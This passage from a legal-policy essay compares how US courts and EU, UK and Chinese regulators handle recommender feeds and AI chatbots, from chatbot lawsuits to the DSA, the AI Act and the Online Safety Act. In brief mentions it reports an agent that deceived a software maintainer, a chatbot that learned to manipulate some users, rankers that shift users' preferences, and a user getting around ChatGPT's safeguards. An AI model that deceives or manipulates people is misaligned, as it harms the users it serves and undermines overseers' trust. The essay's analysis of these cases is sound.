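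The October case relied partly on Meta's own statements, such as Mark Zuckerberg's claim that the company removes harmful misinformation when it sees it. A company can't attribute its own promises to someone else. Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty* objects that any platform will miss some posts that break its rules, so the penalty in effect punishes Meta for imperfect moderation of lawful speech. A platform could protect itself by promising less, but that would do little to make users safer.

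A Ninth Circuit ruling on 10 August 2026 makes more trials likely. Meta and TikTok had tried to appeal immediately after a trial judge refused to dismiss parts of the federal cases under Section 230. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) dismissed the appeals because the court could not hear them yet. Section 230 is only a "defense to liability—not immunity from suit", according to a passage quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). More than 3,000 federal lawsuits can therefore continue, as Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026) reported. The judges didn't decide whether Section 230 covers the design features, so the companies may still win on that question, but only after they have paid for a trial and handed over their documents.

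### Is a chatbot's answer a product or speech?

People who sue chatbot companies have less reason to separate design from content, because the company's model wrote the content. But the harm they allege came from words, and American courts are reluctant to treat words as defective goods. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it to pick and eat mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass.

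A chatbot can discuss mushrooms as a book does, and a worried user may follow its instructions as a pilot follows a chart. Unlike a book or a chart, it also responds to what the user says.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a character on the companion app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her case proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

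The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Citing Barrett's concurrence, she wanted an explanation of why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

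The parents of Adam Raine, whose death led to the best-known suit against OpenAI, make similar claims. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger, was negligent, and broke California's law on unfair business practices. OpenAI blames misuse of the product and, according to press reports, also invokes Section 230. That defence would require a court to find that somebody other than OpenAI provided ChatGPT's answers. Adam supplied the prompts, but a court would have to stretch the statute's wording to treat him as the sole author of the replies. Florida has since sued OpenAI too.

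The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected to Conway's ruling. It argues that text and images are expression whatever tool produces them. Developers shape a model's answers through its training material and the rules they give it, much as video game makers shape scenes that players set in motion. The Supreme Court has protected video games as speech since 2011. People also use chatbots to write and learn. FIRE points out that existing exceptions to free speech, such as fraud and defamation, would still apply to AI.

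The argument from readers' rights applies whether or not a machine has rights. In a paper that Masnick quotes, Corbin Barthold notes that the Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive foreign propaganda and to possess obscene material at home. The Court has also refused to make booksellers strictly liable for every book they stock, because booksellers who feared liability would carry fewer books. A chatbot company that feared liability for every answer might likewise refuse to discuss suicide, even with someone who needed help.

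Peter Salib, a law professor, argues the opposing case in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). A company trains a model to be able to say almost anything, so no particular answer communicates what the company wants to say. The model isn't a person with rights, and the user usually doesn't know what it will write. Salib also thinks regulating outputs is one of the few practical ways to make powerful models safe, so full constitutional protection would leave lawmakers few options.

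Salib's first point is strong when a model invents facts. Nobody at OpenAI had a view about Mark Walters or wanted to accuse him of anything. The point is weaker when a company steers the answers, as xAI did when it rewrote Grok's instructions to make it less politically correct. Grok's answers then at least partly expressed what people at xAI wanted it to say. The same steering would make it harder for xAI to deny responsibility for the results.

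Readers' rights seem a better basis for protecting chatbots than the company's wishes, because a person can learn from an answer that nobody intended. But a right to receive information doesn't usually prevent a court from asking whether the seller took reasonable care. Conway's approach, which allows claims about missing age checks but not about ideas, respects both interests. It is hard to apply when the alleged defect is that the model encouraged a suicidal child, because that defect consists of words.

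### State laws on feeds and on chatbots

State legislatures have written separate laws for the two technologies, and they regulate feeds more strictly. In 2024, New York passed a law similar to California's SB 976. California went further in September 2026 with AB 1709, which will ban addictive feeds and autoplay for under-16s from January 2027, even if their parents consent.

The main laws on companion chatbots allow them but impose duties on their operators. California's SB 243 and a New York law, both from 2025, apply to chatbots that imitate a continuing human relationship.

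| | Addictive feeds | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the laws mainly protect | Minors | All users, with extra rules for minors in California |
| What they restrict | Ranking based on information about the user | Little of the ordinary conversation |
| What they require | Parental consent under SB 976, or no such feed at all for under-16s under AB 1709 | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and a plan for users who mention suicide |
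| Attention to content | None, in principle | Suicide and, for minors in California, sexual material |
| Who can sue in California | The state's attorney general | Injured users |

Meta, Google and TikTok sued to stop California's AB 1709 on 4 November 2026. Meta's lawyers say it would make the state the "editor, curator and controller of online speech", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). TikTok's complaint describes a mother who has limited her 15-year-old to 30 minutes a day and is happy for the feed to introduce the teenager to musicians and science teachers, a decision AB 1709 would overrule. TikTok's example is a better objection than the general one about editing, because it identifies a parent and a child who would both lose something and doesn't depend on whether TikTok's feed counts as speech.

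The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued before the law passed that it would amount to a complete ban on social media for teenagers, because recommendations are basic to these platforms (Jefferson Public Radio's *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court by Meta* (2026)). That seems exaggerated, since children under 16 may keep their accounts and platforms can still show them posts by date. These children would probably use the apps less, which is what the legislature wanted.

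Reminding users every three hours that a chatbot isn't human is a much weaker measure. A lonely teenager usually knows that already, and neither chatbot law stops a company from using what the teenager has confided to keep the conversation going. Under SB 976, a company would need a parent's permission to use the same information to choose videos for the teenager's feed.

The feed laws also have a gap because they focus on selection. SB 976 defines an addictive feed as one that ranks media "generated or shared by users", and AB 1709 has a similar definition. An app like Sora would probably count, because people write the prompts and share the results. But if a platform generated its own videos to suit each child, as in the generative recommender that Wang's team proposed, no user would have generated or shared them, so SB 976 as worded would not restrict a feed that showed only those videos.

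## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and China regulate the two?

American courts mostly ask who wrote a harmful post or answer and whether a victim can sue over it. Lawmakers in the European Union, Britain and China have also given companies duties that apply before anyone is hurt, and regulators check whether companies comply. The European Union has one main law for platforms and another for AI. Britain applies a law about online sharing and search to some chatbots, and China began with a single set of rules for both selecting and generating content.

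### What Europe requires of a feed

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. It defines a recommender system as one that suggests information to users or determines its order or prominence, so the term covers search rankings as well as feeds.

Every platform above the size of a small business must explain the "main parameters" of its recommender in its terms and conditions. The explanation must name the most important criteria, give reasons for their relative importance, and tell users how they can change the parameters. X disclosed far more when it published its ranking weights. A platform could presumably comply by writing that predicted replies count heavily because they indicate interest. Without the weights, nobody could tell whether the baby photo or the insult would come first in the three-post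 example.

Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.
- Once a year, and before major changes, they must assess how their service might spread illegal content or harm elections, fundamental rights, children or mental health. They must then reduce the risks.
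- They must pay for a yearly independent audit.
- They must give approved researchers access to internal data about those risks. The detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025.

A feed without profiling can be chronological or, for example, a list of the country's most-watched videos. Platforms don't have to make it the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choice of such a feed, because its apps kept returning them to the personalised one.

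The duty to reduce risks can extend to a platform's ranking formula, as TikTok's case shows. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objects that the feed keeps recommending videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who interact with them. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, the Commission also considers the "not interested" button too weak, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over what users say they want. The Commission suggests giving stated preferences more weight in the scoring formula or no longer using viewing time to choose videos, which would mean setting its weight to zero.

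The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to properly assess or reduce the risk of sending diet videos to people with eating disorders, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone at TikTok wanted to send them. TikTok can still contest the finding, and if it loses, the fine could reach 6% of its worldwide turnover.

According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report from December 2026, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA but had fined only three companies: the online shops AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million), and X (€120 million). Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

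### What Europe requires of a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system broadly enough to include recommenders, listing both "recommendations" and "content" as possible outputs. But most of the Act's duties depend on a system's purpose or its model's capabilities. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of these duties.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
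| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | Companies that sell or use the system | February 2025 |
| Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Telling people that they are talking to a machine | Companies that provide the chatbot | August 2026 |
| Labels on deepfakes | Organisations and professionals who use AI to make them | August 2026 |
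| Machine-readable marks in generated content | Companies that provide the generator | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| No AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | Companies that sell or use the system | December 2026 |
| Safety checks on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Mainly the companies that provide them | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

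The ban on manipulation applies to both kinds of AI. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's choices and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. In principle, the ban could therefore cover a ranker that learned to change its users' preferences, as in Carroll's simulations, or a chatbot that learned to manipulate 2% of its users. A regulator would find it hard to prove a violation with a real feed, because the measured effects on any one person are usually small.

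General-purpose models have extra duties if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers usually estimate training at about six calculations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

which is well above the threshold. Its developer has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

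Belli, who worked on the DSA's rules on data access, objects that the AI Act relies mainly on self-assessment, in which the company runs the tests, chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour. He prefers European food law, which defines what "safe" means and lets public authorities take samples. He is right that researchers have stronger rights to a platform's data than to a chatbot's, but the DSA also has platforms write their own risk assessments.

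On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament voted to expand the AI Act's list of high-risk systems to include those that very large social media platforms use to recommend users' posts. The platforms would have had to meet the Act's standards for risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. The final Act omits this entry because negotiators for Parliament and the national governments dropped it before reaching agreement that December. They kept another of Parliament's additions, which covers systems meant to influence how people vote.

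The negotiators probably wanted to avoid overlap with the DSA, though they met behind closed doors and their reasons aren't on the public record. The AI Act's preamble supports this explanation. When a very large platform builds an AI model into its service, the DSA's risk rules apply, and the platform is presumed to have met the matching duties in the AI Act unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the arrangement works only if the platform's risk assessment mentions the model.

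### X and Grok before the regulators

Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports mentioned Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The DSA also covers a platform's "related systems", so it can apply to Grok even if another company made it. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system.

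She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features. The same day, it extended an older case about X's recommender to include the switch to a ranking model based on Grok. X is therefore under investigation for both Grok's image generation and a related model's ranking of posts. Vergnolle's article of 3 December treats the Grok investigation as still undecided.

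The only fine on X so far concerns neither subject. The Commission imposed it in December 2025, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users and expose them to scams. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. Meanwhile, MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission has approved X's plan for complying with the rules.

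Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed its new ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect that week, because it could have enforced the DSA more vigorously instead. That seems right for Grok's account on X, which the DSA already covers. But a company whose undressing app only gives the picture to its customer doesn't run a social network, so it has no comparable duties under the DSA, though the ban does apply to it.

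French prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation that also covers both technologies. They began in 2025 with complaints about X's algorithm and later added Grok's output. According to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle links to, they suspect Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value. No court has yet ruled on that suspicion. If it were proved, the pictures would look like more than misuse that a company had tolerated. Indonesia and Malaysia acted faster, temporarily blocking Grok in January 2026.

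The DSA also covers one major chatbot that isn't attached to a social network. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that on 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web in response to prompts. From January 2027, OpenAI must therefore assess ChatGPT's effects on children and mental health. Yet the most serious allegations against ChatGPT, such as those of Adam Raine's parents, have little to do with web search. A companion chatbot with as many users but no search function would be much harder to classify as a search engine.

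### Who compensates the victim in Europe?

Fines under these laws go to public funds, so an injured person must claim compensation separately. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

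EU countries must still write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. Software counts as a product, whether it ranks posts or writes answers. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the company was careless. If the technology is too complicated for the victim to realistically prove the case, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

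The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damaged reputations or purely financial losses. The parents of a child who died after following a chatbot's advice might have a claim, but a dentist whom a chatbot falsely called a fraud would have to rely on national law.

European courts will also face the American question of whether a chatbot's answer is a product or speech. The directive's preamble excludes information from what counts as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper with harmful health advice was not a defective product. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on a sore joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. A chatbot company could argue that its model's bad advice is also information. The comparison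 is imperfect because the software itself composes the advice for a particular user, so the fault may lie in how the software works.

In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, and his adviser Francesco Vogelezang propose a law specifically for chatbots. They describe conversations with chatbots as "half-synthetic relationships", in which only one side is human, and want a binding duty to anticipate, prevent and answer for foreseeable harm. The duty would be stricter towards children and people in crisis. The law would specify when the developer or the company offering the chatbot has to pay, and how far a victim shares responsibility.

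They want to revive the AI Liability Directive, at least for chatbots, and to cover addictive chatbot design in a planned consumer law. They also called for generative models to be treated as very large search engines, which the Commission did with ChatGPT seven months later.

Their claim that no one is legally responsible for what AI says is too strong, since national negligence law and the new directive can both apply. Their proposal would still help when a court decides that harmful advice is information and not a product. Its most difficult part is shared responsibility. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine got around ChatGPT's safeguards, and a rule that reduced compensation when users do this could weaken protection for the people the proposal is most meant to help.

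### Sharing, searching or pornography in Britain

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to search services and to services where users can encounter each other's content. According to Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, the Act's duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025, and it should be fully implemented by mid-2027. Companies have to consider how their algorithms spread illegal or harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, expects platforms to keep material that encourages suicide or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. Unlike the DSA, the Act doesn't require companies to offer a feed without profiling.

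Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that AI-generated content that users share on such a service is regulated like content made by people. Under the statute, user content includes anything a user makes with an automated tool, which should cover a picture that Grok posts on X at a user's request. But a bot can't count as a "user" if the platform controls it, so if X had Grok post videos nobody had requested, they would probably fall outside the rules on user content. California's SB 976 has a similar gap for a feed that makes its own videos.

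Ofcom (2026) set out how the Act treats chatbots on 3 February:

| What the chatbot does | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Makes an image that a user shares with other users | Yes, in the same way as other user content |
| Answers by searching several websites | Yes, as search content |
| Makes a pornographic image privately | Only through a duty to check users' ages |
| Gives any other private answer without a search | No |

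Ofcom had opened an investigation into X on 12 January, but under these rules it couldn't investigate illegal images that people made with the separate Grok app. Ofcom has also fined an AI nudification site under the age-check rule for lacking robust checks. Such checks protect children from the site but don't help the people whose photographs it alters to make them look naked.

Ofcom's case against X covers whether the company assessed the risk before introducing Grok's features, tried to keep illegal images from users and removed them quickly. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom also planned to audit X and Grok using its own accounts and devices. In October 2026, Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had complied, but it had not yet issued even a provisional decision. X had meanwhile fixed gaps in its age checks, and Ofcom dropped the questions about children's access to harmful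 content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* states that the regulator made no findings on those questions.

Ofcom had more success through negotiation. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, stopped the Grok app from making pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothes, even though Ofcom had no power to investigate that part of the service. The company later blocked pornographic images for people with British internet addresses and sexually explicit conversations with its companion characters. It could presumably reverse at least the voluntary changes without breaking the Act.

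The UK government promised to make all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content. In March, it proposed letting ministers rewrite large parts of the Online Safety Act, with Parliament limited to a yes-or-no vote (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). Critics feared that companies would lobby ministers directly. Both bills containing these proposals have become law, but Ofcom's October update mentions no new power over chatbots.

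Criminal law has changed more clearly. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one. Mondaq's *UK Government Commits To Introducing Social Media Restrictions For Children* reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it a crime to make or supply nudification tools and gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images. These offences deal with directed harm, so they wouldn't apply to a chatbot that encouraged a lonely user to stop taking medication.

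### When an agent does the posting

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues argue that regulators usually assume a company knows its risks and controls them. An agent weakens both assumptions because it chooses its own actions. The company that trained the model may know its weaknesses but not how a customer will use it, and the customer who knows the use does not know those weaknesses. The researchers work at Queen Mary University of London, and Microsoft funded the project.

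A business might tell an AI agent to promote it online, and the agent might then decide what to post and ask the platform's own AI to write it. The post would probably count as content generated by "a user" under the UK's Online Safety Act, even though the business might not know what it said. The Act includes content that a user makes with an automated tool, and the business chose to use the agent.

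Reed and colleagues see a similar gap in the DSA, which is built around information that users provide. They cite Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, who argue that a post written jointly by a user and the platform's AI falls outside the DSA. If so, the platform would escape some duties but lose the DSA's protection for companies that merely host other people's material. Reed's team adds that someone scrolling an endless feed hasn't clearly requested the posts in it. This seems less of a problem, because the DSA's definition of making a post public refers to a request from the person who posted it.

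Whether an organisation is liable also depends on the type of duty the law imposes. The Dutch tax authority used software that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as possible fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, because data protection law makes an organisation responsible for the result when it chooses to use such a system. The DSA and the Online Safety Act mostly require sensible precautions, so a platform that took them could comply even if its AI caused serious harm that nobody had asked for.

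Rules about precautions can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that monitors its agent closely collects evidence that regulators can use against it, while one that barely monitors its agent can claim it didn't know about any problems. Reed and colleagues would extend regulation to the companies that supply the models and give human overseers live access to an agent's logs, possibly with the power to suspend the agent.

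They also suggest judging an AI by whether it did at least as well as a person would have in the same situation. This standard suits agents. The AISI agent that deceived a software maintainer would have failed it, even though nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. The standard is harder to apply to a feed, because nobody has ever ranked thousands of posts by hand for each of several hundred million people.

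### China's rules for both kinds

China's 2022 rules on algorithmic recommendation cover five kinds of technology: generation and synthesis, personalised recommendation, ranking, search and filtering, and dispatching. The same rules therefore applied to companies that suggested songs, synthesised voices or assigned orders to delivery riders. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, then issued more specific rules as generative AI spread.

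| Rules | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic recommendation | March 2022 | Explain how the system works, let users turn off personalisation and avoid designs that cause addiction |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Verify users' identities, label convincing fakes and tell users to get consent before they alter someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Use lawful training data, stop illegal output and retrain or otherwise correct the model |
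| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file |
| Human-like AI | July 2026 | Limit the risks of emotional dependence |

China's 2022 rules let users turn off personalisation and delete the personal tags that a recommender uses. Unlike in Europe, the right to turn off personalisation isn't limited to very large platforms. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

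China's rules on generative AI give the company that provides the service the responsibilities of a content producer. American courts are still debating whether such a company counts as one. Under China's rules, if a chatbot falsely says a dentist was convicted of fraud, its provider can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that no person wrote the sentence. China also has less of a regulatory gap for a feed that makes its own videos, because the generator's provider is responsible for the videos and the recommendation rules govern how the feed ranks them.

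The labelling rules require the generator's provider to add labels, users to declare AI-made content when they post it, and platforms to check the files. A platform marks a post as AI-generated if it finds the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if it only detects signs of AI. These three levels allow for more uncertainty than the single "AI-made" label that many Western platforms use.

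The Chinese regulator's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They also required a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. That is a much stronger measure than the reminders in California's law on companion chatbots, but it would also cost more, and companies might withdraw some products instead.

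China's rules protect the state as well as users. Platforms must promote "mainstream values" and use human editors for prominent places such as trending lists, and generative services must uphold "core socialist values". A platform that ranked posts only by predicted clicks could break the rules by failing to promote mainstream values. Judge Davila's reasoning gives deliberate editorial choices more protection from the American government than automatic ranking, whereas Chinese law requires such choices and lets the government decide what they should favour. These powers can be used to reduce addiction or remove dissent, and outsiders have little independent evidence about how officials use them.

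### Triggers, duties and gaps

| Jurisdiction and law | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | Running a platform or search engine, with further duties above 45 million monthly users | The company that runs the service | Private chatbots without search, and possibly posts written by a platform's own AI |
| EU, AI Act | Making a general-purpose model, generating synthetic content, or a banned or high-risk use | The model's developer, the system's provider or the organisation that uses it | Most ordinary ranking, and most false or flattering answers |
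| EU, Product Liability Directive | A defective product that injures someone | Mainly the manufacturer | Lost reputation, purely financial loss and perhaps bad advice |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Sharing between users, searching several sites, or pornography | The company that runs the service | Other private chatbot answers, and posts that a platform's AI makes unasked |
| UK, criminal law on intimate images | Making or requesting an image without consent, or supplying a tool for it | The user or the supplier of the tool | Harmful behaviour that nobody requested |
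| China, rules on algorithms and AI | Offering recommendation or generation to the public | The provider, with some labelling duties for platforms and users | Generative systems that aren't open to the public, and independent checks on the state's own influence |
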